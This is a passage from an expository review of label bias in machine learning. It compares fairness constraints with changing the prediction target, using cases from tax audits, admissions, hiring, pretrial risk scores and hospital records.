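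They tested the method on images of handwritten digits. They relabelled a random 20% of the training images as the digit 2, then required the model to predict 2 about 10% of the time, which is how often 2 appears in the true labels.

| Training method | Accuracy on true labels |
|---|---|
| Faulty labels, no constraint | 88.18% |
| Faulty labels, post-hoc constraint | 89.79% |
| Faulty labels, in-training constraint | 94.05% |
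| Faulty labels, reweighting | 96.16% |
| True labels | 97.85% |

The post-hoc constraint recovered only about a sixth of the lost accuracy, even though the mislabelling was random. Four fifths of the labels for each digit were still correct, so ideal training would still have learned the right digits. The network had probably fitted individual faulty labels, and a cut-off can't reverse that. All three remedies also had an advantage in this test, because the researchers supplied the correct rate. Jiang and Nachum also tried their method on five standard fairness datasets, but they could measure errors only against the recorded labels, so those results don't show whether the method repaired anything.

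Reweighting can miss a bias when two faults in the data cancel out. In a case equivalent to one Blum and Stangl describe, group B has 400 people, of whom 100 would succeed. The records omit 200 of the 300 who would fail and mislabel half of those who would succeed, leaving 50 recorded successes among 200 people. The recorded success rate is still 25%, so reweighting changes nothing, even though half of those who would succeed are recorded as failures.

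In *Tuning Fairness by Marginalizing Latent Target Labels*, Kehrenberg, Chen and Quadrianto (2018) argue that a developer who demands demographic parity, or equal selection rates, when the recorded success rates differ is treating some of the labels as wrong. Their method makes this explicit by training a model to predict an unseen correct label, which a second step converts into the recorded one. For the college, believing that half of B has potential while the records show 30% means believing that a success in B is recorded with probability 0.3/0.5, or 60%. They note that the correct rate cannot be estimated from the data. Their simplest version also assumes that a person's features give no further information about whether the label is wrong, so it fits the example of the forgetful clerk but not that of the poor schools.

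*ProbLog4Fairness* (Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues, 2025) lets developers write down the suspected bias as a short program. For example, they might write that lenders refuse 10% of the people from poor neighbourhoods who could repay. The model predicts who can repay, the program converts this into a prediction of who got a loan, and training compares that prediction with the records. A program can describe a bias that depends on almost any characteristic, including a bias that reorders people within a group. But somebody must supply the 10%, from knowledge of the field or from a small sample with both biased and correct labels. If the developers try to learn the rate and the model together from biased records, many different combinations of the two fit equally well.

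The college could use such a sample to check directly whether a better measure ranks a few hundred people from B in the same order as the grade records do. If it does, new cut-offs will be enough; otherwise, the college needs a new target.

### Experiments with planted bias

Researchers usually cannot see the true labels, so they take data they trust, deliberately corrupt the training labels and test against the originals. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, did this with seven datasets, changing some of the disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative. They imposed no constraint, so their results show the effect of the bias without any correction. Changing 20% of those positive labels raised the gap in true positive rates between men and women from 8 to 21 percentage points in census data on income and from 1 to 9 points in chest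 X-rays. Changing all of them raised the gaps to 55 and 48 points. In census data on employment, however, changing all of them raised the gap between ethnic groups only from 5 to 9 points.

The difference depends mostly on how accurately a person's group can be predicted from the other features. The prediction is almost perfect in the X-rays and much less accurate in the employment data, where the damage spread to both groups. In most datasets, removing the disadvantaged group from the training data had a much smaller effect than mislabelling it. When 20% of the labels were changed, leaving the group out often produced a smaller gap than including it.

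These models did not receive the group as an input, which matters for the rule about order. If records mislabel a share $\nu$ of the successes in B at random and the model has to guess who belongs to B, it learns

$$\tilde q(x) = q(x)\,\big[1 - \nu \Pr(G=B \mid x,\, Y=1)\big].$$

The more an applicant resembles typical successful members of B, the more the model lowers their score. Two equally able women can then get different scores because only one mentions a women's club. Leaving group membership out of the model therefore turns a bias that is uniform within each group into one that changes how people rank within a group, unless the remaining features identify the group perfectly.

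*Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* reports the closest experiment to the college example. The researchers took 1,112 real applications to a master's programme, which admissions officers had scored from 4 to 20, and treated those scores as the truth. They then raised men's scores and lowered women's by a random amount that averaged up to 2.5 points. They trained a model to predict the altered scores from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that summarise each applicant's documents, and admitted the 20% of applicants with the highest predictions. At the highest level of bias, almost no women were admitted, and the average true score of the admitted class fell.

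*Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* compares its own method with one that removes information about gender from the embeddings, which pushes decisions towards demographic parity. That method admitted a weaker class than the paper's own, probably because it ignored real differences between the men and women who applied. The paper's own method kept the biased scores as the target but replaced the embeddings with 396 measures that admissions officers considered relevant, such as grades in particular courses. These measures reveal little about gender, so the model had few ways to learn the bias, and it admitted the strongest and most gender-balanced classes at every level of bias. The paper didn't test separate cut-offs for men and women. These might also have worked, since the planted bias was the same on average for every woman, but only if the programme had known what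 share of women to admit.

The same method did less well when the researchers introduced a bias in favour of economics, business and engineering graduates. Most of those graduates were men, but the bias also changed the ranking of applicants within each gender. The 396 measures include an applicant's main subject, so the model could learn this bias directly, and the quality of the class declined as the bias grew. Separate cut-offs for men and women could not have corrected the ranking within each gender either.

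In tests on images, two fairness constraints narrowed the accuracy gap between groups only partly or not at all. Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, trained models to outline faces in photographs after trimming the edges of the correct outlines for half of the women. Measured against the untrimmed outlines, the models were 5.5 percentage points less accurate for women than for men. The gap was 5.6 points with a penalty for violating demographic parity and 5.7 with a penalty for violating equalized odds. But the penalties narrowed the gap from 4.4 to about 3.5 points on microscope images of cells and from 19.6 to about 14 on photographs of skin lesions, where average accuracy fell by about two points.

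The faulty outlines also made the problem hard to measure. When Parikh and colleagues trimmed 75% of the women's outlines instead of 50%, the true gap grew from 5.5 to 17.0 points, but the gap measured against the faulty outlines shrank from 11.4 to 10.0. A team that tuned its constraint to the measured gap would have thought the disparity was shrinking. The researchers' remedy teaches the model how each group's outlines were drawn, then applies the men's style to everyone. It cut the gap to 0.5 points when 50% of the women's outlines were trimmed, but it requires knowing which group has the more accurate labels.

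### Arrests, crimes and neighbourhoods

The risk scores that judges consult before trial are meant to predict crime, but developers train them on arrests or convictions, and arrests are more common where there are more police. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023) show in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* that giving a model more information can make this problem worse.

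Suppose two people each have two past arrests. Police catch one offence in two in the first person's neighbourhood and one in ten in the second person's. From these rates, we would estimate that the first person has committed about 4 offences and the second about 20. Two arrests are too few for a reliable estimate, so a sensible forecast of future offences would lie closer to the average, say 8 and 16. These forecasts imply 4 future arrests for the first person and 1.6 for the second. A model that uses neighbourhood and predicts arrests correctly will rate the first person as the greater risk, though the second will probably commit twice as many offences. A model that uses only past arrests will rate them equally, which is less wrong.

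The general condition follows from a short calculation. Let $Y$ be the true outcome, $\hat Y_X$ the prediction of the recorded outcome from features $X$, and $\hat Y_{XZ}$ the prediction that also uses an extra feature $Z$. The extra feature changes the expected squared error about the true outcome by

$$E\big[\operatorname{Var}(\hat Y_{XZ} \mid X)\big] - 2\,E\big[\operatorname{Cov}(\hat Y_{XZ},\, Y \mid X)\big].$$

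The first term is never negative. If people who are alike in $X$ get higher predictions when their true risk is lower, the covariance is negative and the extra feature does harm. For models whose predictions change linearly with $Z$, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues derive a simple test. The feature should be left out if, among otherwise similar people, it goes up with the recorded outcome and down with the true one, or the reverse. We can check only the relationship with the recorded outcome, because the training data contain no true outcomes.

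Zanger-Tishler and colleagues applied the idea to 25,918 felony arrests in a large American county. One model used age and past arrests, and another also used whether the arrest was in a heavily policed district. Since nobody knows who really reoffended, they simulated crimes under a range of assumptions about how strongly neighbourhood affects behaviour. Whether the model should use location depended on which assumption they made.

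The master's applications show the same pattern with outcomes the researchers could check. Adding the embeddings to the 396 measures improved the model's predictions of the biased scores but worsened its predictions of the original ones.

This only appears to contradict Rambachan and colleagues, whose planner should use every available feature. Their planner also translates predicted arrests into beliefs about crime, and to do that she needs to know how heavily the police patrol each neighbourhood. A court that reads the score as a risk of crime skips this step. Separate cut-offs for Black and white defendants would not replace it, because two defendants of the same race can live in neighbourhoods with very different policing, and the score would still rank them in the wrong order.

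## What each approach cost when both were tried on the same data

In their study of US tax audits, Black and colleagues tried both remedies on the same taxpayers. They compared models that predicted whether a taxpayer had underpaid, with fairness constraints imposed, to models that predicted how much the taxpayer had underpaid. They then estimated how much unpaid tax the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) would have found with each version.

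### About a million audits to allocate

The study used random audits of returns for 2010 to 2014, in which the IRS had checked each return almost line by line. Black and colleagues trained each model on three quarters of these returns and used it to rank the rest. They then simulated auditing the top 0.644%, the IRS's average audit rate in those years, which the paper equates to 1,125,000 audits.

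Black and colleagues judge fairness across income groups by vertical equity, a principle from public finance that requires a policy to take proper account of relevant differences between people. Underpayment becomes more common as income rises, and the amounts are largest in the top tenth. Yet after 2010 the IRS audited people with incomes between about $6,700 and $26,000 at a higher rate than any higher income group. Black and colleagues therefore wanted audit rates to rise with income. They divided taxpayers by income into ten groups of equal size and compared each model with an imaginary auditor who knew exactly what everyone owed and would have found $29.4 billion a year.

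Their main classifier was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. They imposed the in-training constraints with Agarwal and colleagues' method. An audit counts as finding nothing if it uncovers less than $200.

| Prediction and constraint | Unpaid tax found | Audits finding nothing | Cost of audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of underpayment, no constraint | $3.05 billion | 3.5% | $0.08 billion |
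| Probability, demographic parity in training | $2.75 billion | 8.0% | $0.07 billion |
| Probability, equal true positive rates in training | $0.69 billion | 12.4% | $0.15 billion |
| Probability, equalized odds in training | $0.53 billion | 13.6% | $0.15 billion |
| Probability, audit rates never falling with income, imposed afterwards | $3.00 billion | 4.0% | $0.10 billion |
| Dollars owed, no constraint | $10.22 billion | 23.3% | $0.50 billion |

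### Equal in the training data, unequal in the audits

The in-training constraints reduced revenue by 10%, 77% and 83%, and all three increased the share of fruitless audits. They also failed to equalise the audits. The model with demographic parity met its constraint on the training data, flagging between 35% and 37% of every income group. But the IRS can audit fewer than one taxpayer in 150, far fewer than the model flagged, and the taxpayers at the very top of the model's ranking included almost nobody from the four highest income groups.

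The other two constraints probably had little effect on training for a different reason. The forest caught about 98% or more of the underpayers in every income group in the training data, which suggests that it had largely memorised them. A model that catches nearly every underpayer satisfies equal true positive rates almost automatically, but that equality doesn't carry over to new returns. The collapse in revenue is harder to explain, and the paper calls it surprising. Agarwal and colleagues' method returns a random mixture of models built for yes-or-no decisions, and the mixing may have scrambled the order of the top-ranked returns.

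Black and colleagues also tried Hardt and colleagues' post-hoc method. With demographic parity or equal true positive rates, the audit rate in each income group did not change, because the method moves each group's threshold for a yes-or-no answer, and people near that threshold are far from the top 0.644%. Equalized odds did move the audits, but the paper is inconsistent about where. According to the text, they shifted towards low earners, but according to the tables of error rates, they were all in the top income group. The paper gives no revenue figures for any of these versions.

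The failure has more to do with the choice of threshold than with post-hoc constraints in general. To equalise audit rates, the IRS could simply take the highest-scoring 0.644% of each income group. Black and colleagues did something similar when they required that audit rates never fall as income rises. They kept the classifier's scores and solved

$$\max_{a} \sum_i w_i\, a_i\, \hat\pi_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad A_1 \le A_2 \le \dots \le A_{10},$$

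with the total number of audits fixed. Here $\hat\pi_i$ is the predicted probability that taxpayer $i$ underpaid, $a_i$ is their chance of an audit, $w_i$ is the number of taxpayers they represent, and $A_b$ is the number of audits in income group $b$.

This constraint cost $50 million, less than 2% of revenue, so a post-hoc constraint can be cheap if it governs the audits that will actually take place. But its effect was limited, because it only required the IRS to audit richer people at the same rate as the fourth income group, which the classifier selected most often. The solution applied one rate to all seven groups from the fourth upwards.

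### Why predicting dollars moved the audits

The model that predicted dollar amounts found more than three times as much unpaid tax as the unconstrained classifier. Its audit rates also rose almost steadily with income, although it had no fairness constraint. A second type of model trained on dollar amounts found $10.20 billion, nearly as much as the first.

Leaving aside small errors and overpayments, the amount a taxpayer can be expected to owe is the product of two things:

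$$E[\delta \mid x] \approx \Pr(\delta > 200 \mid x) \times E[\delta \mid \delta > 200,\, x],$$

where $\delta$ is the unpaid tax in dollars and $x$ is what the IRS can see on the return. A classifier estimates only the probability. Black and colleagues suggest that mistakes on the returns of lower earners are easier to predict, so a model in search of near-certainties will choose those returns even when the amounts are small. The random forest did not audit anyone in the top fifth by income.

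A better classifier made this problem worse. A simple linear model, similar to the kind the IRS has historically used, led to more fruitless audits than the random forest (12.8% against 3.5%) but found twice as much money, $6.07 billion. The random forest was better at identifying people who had underpaid by at least $200, but that is of little use to the IRS if most of them owe only slightly more.

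Keeping the yes-or-no question but raising its threshold can also fix this. When Black and colleagues raised the threshold from $200 to $10,000, the audits selected by the random forest found about $10 billion and fell almost exclusively on high earners. But a threshold of $5,000 increased the focus on low earners. At $10,000, 64% of audits counted as failures, though some of those may have found several thousand dollars.

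### More fruitless audits, and a budget that reverses the result

Nearly a quarter of the audits chosen by predicted dollars found nothing. At 1,125,000 audits a year, that is about 260,000 people audited needlessly, compared with about 40,000 under the classifier. Most of the 260,000 would probably have high incomes, and an audit is likely to hurt them less than it hurts a family waiting for a refund to pay the rent. Still, a tax authority that cared mainly about leaving honest people alone would prefer the classifier. Black and colleagues also leave open whether people who owe small amounts would cheat more if the IRS stopped looking for them.

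Audits of high earners are also expensive because they often require experienced staff and meetings in person. The total cost rose from $80 million with the classifier to $500 million with the model trained on dollars, but revenue net of costs still rose from $2.97 billion to $9.72 billion. Audits chosen by the classifier brought in nearly $40 for every dollar spent on auditors, against about $20 for the other model, so the classifier does better if the IRS can't get a bigger budget. Black and colleagues estimated that the IRS had been spending $125 million a year. If it had worked down each list until that money ran out, it would have found $3.7 billion with the classifier and $2.2 billion with the model trained on dollars.

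The IRS could find more unpaid tax by ranking taxpayers by the predicted amount owed per dollar of audit cost. Suppose one taxpayer probably owes $12,000 and would cost $1,000 to audit, while another probably owes $1,500 and would cost $25. The IRS would audit the second taxpayer first, because the return is $60 per dollar rather than $12. Ranked this way, the model trained on dollars found $21.1 billion on the same budget, and the classifier found $19.0 billion. But with either model, nearly all of the audits fell on people with low incomes. The predictions were the same as before, so the new ranking alone undid everything that training on dollars had done for low earners.

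These totals probably make the cheap audits look better than they are. The costs come from the IRS's ordinary audits, which for low earners are mostly letters asking about a tax credit, but the amounts come from far more thorough random audits, and a letter would not always uncover as much. The low cost of auditing poor people is also partly a policy choice, because the IRS questions them by mail and treats silence as an admission. Black and colleagues cite a study of one tax credit in which up to 75% of people audited by letter lost because they didn't reply, the letter never arrived or their answer was insufficient.

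### Which kind of underpayment counts

A similar choice of target affects how often taxpayers of different races are audited. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) estimated that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. They used about 148 million returns and 780,000 audits for the 2014 tax year.

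The IRS doesn't record race, so the researchers estimated each taxpayer's probability $b_i$ of being Black from their name and neighbourhood. With $Y_i = 1$ for an audit, one estimate of the gap in audit rates is

$$\hat D = \frac{\sum_i b_i Y_i}{\sum_i b_i} - \frac{\sum_i (1-b_i) Y_i}{\sum_i (1-b_i)}.$$

This estimate is too low if Black taxpayers face more audits than other people with the same $b_i$. Another estimate, the slope of a straight line fitted to audits against $b_i$, is too high if, among people of the same race, those with a higher $b_i$ face more audits. Both conditions held among about 2.5 million taxpayers whom the team matched to North Carolina voter records, where most people state their race. The true gap should therefore lie between the two estimates, which were 0.81 and 1.34 percentage points.

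Most of the gap came from people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, which pays cash to low- and middle-income workers even if they owe no tax. Black claimants were audited at 2.9 to 4.4 times the rate of other claimants. According to public documents, the main programme for auditing this group looks for people who claim credits they don't qualify for. Elzayn and colleagues asked what would happen if the IRS looked for all underreported tax instead, including tax on hidden income. They used the random audits to simulate both policies and kept the share of claimants audited at the actual 1.45%.

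| How the IRS selects credit claimants | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| Actual audits, 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Predicted overclaimed credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| True overclaimed credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Predicted total underreporting | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| True total underreporting | 0.74% | 1.63% |

Better prediction of overclaimed credits would have narrowed the gap but not closed it, since even perfect knowledge of the overclaims gave Black claimants nearly twice as many audits. Black claimants more often claimed a child who didn't qualify. Elzayn and colleagues think one reason is a rule against claiming an unmarried partner's child, which matters more in a group with lower marriage rates. The largest amounts of unpaid tax came from people who hid so much business income that they appeared poor enough for the credit, and these people were disproportionately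 not Black. The credit was worth at most $6,143 in 2014, but the tax someone can avoid by hiding income has no such limit.

Switching targets also raised the average underreported tax found per audit from $5,952 to $10,164. About 90% of audits found some underreporting under the new target, compared with 89% under the old one, whereas the gain in Black and colleagues' study came with more fruitless audits.

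The new audits would still cost more. The IRS spent about $370 to audit a credit claimant with substantial business income and about $23 to audit any other claimant. The share of audits that involve substantial business income would rise from 3% to 93%, so the average cost would rise from about $33 to about $345. That increase is small next to an extra $4,200 per audit, and the racial pattern stayed largely the same after the researchers accounted for costs. But an agency with a fixed number of trained examiners would have to audit fewer people in the short run. Elzayn and colleagues suggest checking more business income by post, and report that the IRS announced in 2023 that it planned to study this.

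None of the simulated policies in the table includes a fairness constraint. The IRS would struggle to add one based on race after training, because it doesn't know anyone's race and would have to estimate it, as the researchers did. Changing the target avoids that problem, but it doesn't make the audit rates equal. Selecting by predicted total underreporting would mean auditing other claimants almost four times as often as Black claimants.

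### Mixing several targets

A mixture of the two targets might bring the audit rates closer together. Elzayn and colleagues didn't test one, but Watson-Daniels and colleagues studied such mixtures in general. They combine the predictions of several models, after putting them on a common scale:

$$\hat y(x;\alpha) = \sum_k \alpha_k\, \hat y^{(k)}(x), \qquad \alpha_k \ge 0, \quad \sum_k \alpha_k = 1.$$

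Here $\hat y^{(k)}$ is the prediction for target $k$, and $\alpha_k$ is its weight. Some agencies already combine predictions this way. For example, a tool for allocating housing to homeless people in Allegheny County adds up three predictions, for inpatient mental health care, a jail booking and at least four emergency visits.

Suppose one patient's predicted cost is 3 standard deviations above average and their predicted number of chronic conditions is 1 above, while a second patient's figures are 1.5 and 2. The first patient ranks higher only if cost has more than 40% of the weight. Watson-Daniels and colleagues call this dependence on the choice of targets "multi-target multiplicity". They measure it as the share of people whose selection depends on the weights.

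The researchers applied the idea to a public dataset that imitates the hospital records in which predicting health instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients selected. When they combined total cost, avoidable cost and chronic conditions as targets, the weights determined whether nearly 5% of patients were selected. When they kept a single target and considered all the models that predicted it almost equally well, the choice of model affected between 1% and just over 2%. In the paper's formulas, the first figure is a share of all patients and the second is a share of those selected, so the two aren't strictly comparable, but changing the target could clearly alter more selections than changing the model.

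The researchers then searched for the weights that selected the most Black patients, and found them to be 5% on total cost, zero on avoidable cost and 95% on chronic conditions. Mixing targets therefore added little in this case to choosing the best single one. The selected group's shares of total costs, avoidable costs and illness were similar to those of the groups chosen by the separate models.

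Mixing has a practical advantage over both usual remedies. The hospital can adjust the weights without retraining any model, as with a post-hoc constraint. It also needs to know patients' race only when it searches for the weights, not for each decision.

But the method can also raise a group's share for reasons unrelated to need. In one of the paper's experiments, the protected group was mostly middle-aged, one target favoured the young and the other favoured the old. Averaging the two ranked middle-aged people highest. This might be a reasonable compromise if both targets were good measures of need. Otherwise, the weights would act as a quota that is harder to notice than a separate threshold. A hospital that uses this method should be able to explain its weights on medical grounds.

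It should also expect complaints from patients who would have been selected under other weights. When the hospital chose the top 10% of patients, more than half of the places went to the same people under every possible weighting, and the choice of weights decided who got the rest.

### When the model only draws up a shortlist

Black and colleagues' constraints failed partly because they applied to a decision the IRS was not going to make. Xu and Zhang, in *Goal Orientation for Fair Machine Learning Algorithms*, found a similar mismatch in hiring. Researchers usually design fair hiring models as though the models made the final choice, but in practice they often pick people to interview.

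This changes what the model should predict. Suppose Alice would almost certainly be a decent employee, with a quality of about 5, while Bob is equally likely to be about 3 or about 6. Alice is better on average, but if the interviewers can spot and reject anyone below 4.5, Bob is the better choice for an interview because he will be hired only if he turns out well. His expected quality given that he passes is 6.1, against 5.5 for Alice.

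Now add a constraint that the minority's selection rate must be at least some fraction of the majority's, and suppose that the model may not use group membership. Xu and Zhang show that a model making the final choice should then rank people by

$$E[y \mid x] + \lambda \Pr(G=B \mid x),$$

where $y$ is job performance, B is the minority group and $\lambda$ depends on how strict the constraint is. The second term rewards applicants for looking like members of the minority. Between two minority applicants, the model may therefore prefer the weaker one because their application looks more typical of the group. A model that chooses people to interview should use the same formula, but with both terms conditional on the applicant passing the interview. It can then take a chance on a strong applicant whose group is uncertain, because the later stage will settle the matter.

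In simulations based on published hiring research, when the constrained model made the final choice, the average quality of the people selected was 17.7% lower than if it had known each applicant's group. When the model chose people for interviews instead, the average loss was 1.8%. The difference mostly reflects the value of holding interviews. To test the target more fairly, Xu and Zhang used both formulas to choose people for interviews and required equal selection rates at the end. To reach the same quality, the formula designed for shortlisting needed 6% to 18% fewer interviews in simulated data and 6% to 14% fewer in records of 7,890 employees of a large American company.

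These savings assume ideal interviewers, who always find the best people on the shortlist and hold the two groups to different standards where the constraint requires it. Real interviewers would do worse, and an employer might not be allowed to tell them to apply different standards. The employee data also rely on supervisors' ratings, which Xu and Zhang treat as accurate. If supervisors underrate minority workers, the better formula will be better at selecting the people whom biased supervisors would rate highly.

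### How far the tax results carry over

The tax study is the strongest evidence that a new target can beat a constraint, but the comparison favored the new target. Black and colleagues measured success in dollars, which gave an advantage to the model trained on dollars. The unconstrained classifier did best on the measure it was built for, the share of audits that find something. The study shows that the classifier had the wrong target for a tax authority that wants revenue, and that constraints could not make up for it.

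The study doesn't show what a constraint would cost once the target is right, because it tested constraints only on the classifier and not on the model that predicted dollars. That model's audit rates already rose almost steadily with income, so requiring them never to fall as income rose would probably have cost very little. A constraint that worked against the pattern of unpaid tax, such as equal audit rates for rich and poor, could have cost much more.

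The losses of 77% and 83% are also not typical of equalising error rates. In Cruz and Hardt's much larger benchmark, post-processing could match or beat every rival method, but models were scored on their decisions about everyone, not on the few people at the top of a ranking. An organisation with very few places should test a constraint on the people it would select.

In the tax data, the same change happened to raise revenue and treat low earners more fairly, because high earners owed the most. The two goals won't always align. If the IRS cared most about overclaimed credits, measuring them more accurately would still lead to more audits of Black claimants than of others.

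The IRS also had unusually good data for the switch. Its files already contained the dollar amounts for a random sample of taxpayers, from audits far more thorough than usual. Black and colleagues acknowledge that even these audits miss some evasion by the rich, so the benefits of the switch may be larger than they estimated. The college with 80 places has no record of its applicants' potential, so it would need to find a way to measure potential before it could follow the IRS example.

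## Whether potential can be measured

To measure potential, a college would have to estimate it from things it can observe, such as recommendations, grades and test scores, and then check whether the estimates are accurate.

### What a good measure has to do

Social scientists have long tried to measure things that nobody can see, such as intelligence or political ideology. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applies the methods they use to predictive models. It starts with reliability, meaning that a measure gives about the same answer twice for a person who hasn't changed. One of its examples is a New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience. A model that rated teachers by their pupils' test results gave him 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, though his teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much.

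A reliable measure can still measure the wrong thing, so Jacobs and Wallach also describe seven aspects of validity. The numbers should look plausible (face validity) and capture the whole concept and nothing else (content validity). They should agree with other sound measures of the same concept (convergent validity) but not vary with unrelated things (discriminant validity). They should predict outcomes that were not used to construct them (predictive validity) and fit what researchers already believe about the concept (hypothesis validity). Using them should not have consequences that people would reject (consequential validity). Jacobs and Wallach treat each of these as a matter of degree.

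The most useful checks on a measure of potential are whether it covers the concept, whether it predicts later performance, and whether the same value predicts the same performance in every group. The hospital's cost score failed the last check, because Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score.

Agreement between measures is weaker evidence of their validity than it seems. Jacobs and Wallach point out that a risk score trained on arrests would probably agree with other scores trained on arrests. A school's grades and its teachers' recommendations could also agree because the same teachers produce both.

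### Asking managers who has potential

Many large companies ask supervisors to rate their employees' potential. On a "Nine Box" grid, a supervisor rates each subordinate's past performance and future potential, each from 1 to 3. *“Potential” and the Gender Promotion Gap* (Benson, Li and Shue, 2022) studies these ratings for 29,809 management-track employees of a large North American retail chain between 2011 and 2015.

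Women were 7.4% more likely than men to get the top performance rating, but 28% less likely to get the top potential rating. About 11.0% of women were promoted each year, compared with 12.6% of men, and the difference in potential ratings accounted for roughly half of that gap. Potential mattered more than performance in these decisions. A potential rating of 3 rather than 2 was associated with an annual promotion rate 9.0 percentage points higher, while the same difference in performance rating was associated with a rate 3.2 points higher.

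The ratings have poor coverage because supervisors had little guidance about what potential meant. Benson and colleagues quote a review that found no agreed definition of potential, either within firms or among academics. But the ratings did help predict later performance. Among employees with the same current performance rating, those with high potential ratings scored about 0.17 points higher for performance a year later than those with low ones.

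They failed the comparison between groups. The figures below come from *Supplemental Appendix for “Potential” and the Gender Promotion Gap* (Benson, Li and Shue, 2025), which accompanies a later version of the paper.

| Rating, on a scale from 1 to 3 | Women's average minus men's |
|---|---|
| Current performance | +0.034 |
| Current potential | −0.083 |
| Performance a year later, given the same current ratings | +0.033 |
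| Potential a year later, given the same current ratings | −0.048 |

Women later performed slightly better than men with the same ratings, but managers still gave women lower ratings for potential. If those lower ratings had reflected a real weakness in women's prospects, the two groups should have performed equally well. The women's advantage was small, at 0.033 points, or about a fifth of the difference between employees with high and low potential ratings.

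The same managers supplied the performance ratings, so the table would look much the same if they had overrated women's performance every year. Benson and colleagues therefore looked at 1,062 employees who at some point had both Nine Box ratings and sales records. Women in this group sold roughly 10% more per hour than men, relative to centrally set goals, and had higher performance ratings but lower potential ratings. That makes inflated performance ratings a less likely explanation, although most managers in the main sample do work that sales figures cannot measure.

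Managers may also have used the potential rating to retain employees who might leave. Men who missed out on a promotion were 32% more likely than usual to leave the firm, and women were 12% more likely. Employees whom the firm considered likely to leave tended to get higher potential ratings the following year. A rating that rises when someone might quit partly measures bargaining power, which is a failure of discriminant validity. But according to the appendix, the perceived risk of leaving explained only 12% to 14% of the gender gap in potential ratings.

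He, Jachimowicz and Moore, whose abstract appears in Lewis (2025), *Her Opportunities*, also found that employers were more likely to designate men than women as having high potential. They attribute this partly to evaluators responding differently to men and women who express passion for their work.

If a college trained a model on such ratings, the model would reproduce the raters' mistakes. Calling the target "potential" could also make it harder to question than first-year grades.

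### The top 4% of every high school

Rank within one's school is a less subjective stand-in for potential. From 2001 to 2011, the University of California guaranteed students in the top 4% of their high school class a place on at least one campus. It calculated the grade averages itself from transcripts, leaving out physical education and many electives. Four campuses (San Diego, Davis, Irvine and Santa Barbara) gave these students a large advantage in admissions.

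A student just above the 4% line might differ from one just below it by one grade in one course. In *What is the value of a UC degree for disadvantaged students?*, a brief the university published in 2022, Bleemer compared students on either side of the line to estimate the effect of admission. Among applicants from the lower-scoring half of high schools, the share who enrolled at the four campuses rose from 32% just below the line to 43% just above it. About half of the additional students would otherwise have gone to the less selective California State University.

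Only about one in eight of the barely eligible applicants changed where they enrolled, so Bleemer divides the average difference at the line by that share. For the graduation rate of the college attended,

$$\text{gain per switcher} = \frac{\text{average gain at the line}}{\text{share who switched}} = \frac{2.8}{0.127} \approx 22 \text{ percentage points}.$$

This method works if eligibility affected people only by changing where they enrolled. By the same method, the switchers' own chance of earning a degree within five years rose by 15 to 20 percentage points (the brief gives several figures), and their annual wages at 28 or 29 rose by about $20,000. *Top Percent Policies and the Return to Postsecondary Selectivity* (Bleemer, 2021), an earlier version, put the gain in degrees at 30 percentage points, so the size of the estimate depends on the analysis. The wage records cover only California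 and omit the self-employed.

In the 2021 version, 75% of such students graduated, close to the average of 77% for the campuses they attended, although their average SAT score was at the 14th percentile of their new classmates' scores. Before the policy began, critics had predicted that many of them would flunk out. *Top Percent Policies and the Return to Postsecondary Selectivity* (2024) reports that the students also earned better college grades than expected. Class rank therefore identified students whom the SAT would have missed.

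It is less clear that the comparison with schoolmates made the difference. According to the brief, these students had much lower SAT scores than their new classmates but similar high school grades, so the results may show that grades are a better guide than the SAT, whatever the school. Joyce, Afrouzi Khosroshahi and colleagues (2026) support that reading in *Standardized Test Scores and Academic Performance at a Public University System*, where they found that a rise in high school grades was four to six times as predictive of graduation within six years as a comparable rise in SAT scores. To show that rank predicts anything beyond grades, a study would have to compare students with equal grades and different ranks.

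Rank also adjusts for differences between schools but not between homes, so a doctor's child at a poor school gets the same help as a classmate who works evenings. Depending on the version of the study, between a third and a half of those who benefited did not come from lower-income families. The evidence concerns students near the 4% line, so we can infer little from it about others, such as those in the top 20% of a weak school.

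The 2021 version also distinguishes doing well at a selective university from benefiting by going there. The universities' ranking of applicants predicted who would succeed later, but not who would benefit most from a selective campus. Suppose one applicant has a 90% chance of graduating wherever they go, and another has a 75% chance at a selective campus and 50% elsewhere. A model that predicts graduation would favor the first applicant, while a college that wants to admit the students it would help most would choose the second. Potential could mean either the chance of success or the benefit from attending, and a developer has to decide which before choosing the column of data to predict.

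### Reading a score in its context

A college can also adjust an applicant's results for the conditions behind them. The College Board, which runs the SAT, supplied data for this purpose for several years through a service called Landscape. Higher Education Today's *New College Board Service Provides Additional Admissions, Student Advising Resources* (2019) reports that the College Board piloted the service for three years before wider use in the 2019–20 admissions cycle. Insight Into Academia's *College Board Ends Admissions Tool Amid Federal Pressure* lists median family income, crime rates and characteristics of the high school among the data. The service did not use race.

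Landscape described an applicant's surroundings but left it to the reader to decide how much they mattered. To turn such data into a measure, a college needs a formula. A simple one is

$$\text{adjusted score} = s - \kappa\,(\bar s_c - \bar s),$$

where $s$ is the applicant's score, $\bar s_c$ is the average at their school, $\bar s$ is the average across all schools, and $\kappa$ is the share of the difference between schools that the college puts down to circumstances. Take an applicant who scored 1200 at a school averaging 950 and another who scored 1350 at a school averaging 1250. With $\kappa = 0$ the second is ahead by 150 points, and with $\kappa = 1$ the first is ahead by 150. They tie at one half.

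The college could estimate $\kappa$ from its past students. If students from a school that averages 100 points less get the same college grades as students from an average school who scored 30 points more, $\kappa$ is 0.3. The college can use that estimate to predict how people will perform there as it is now. If it cares about how they would have performed with equal schooling, it might want a higher value, but it can't estimate that value from its records.

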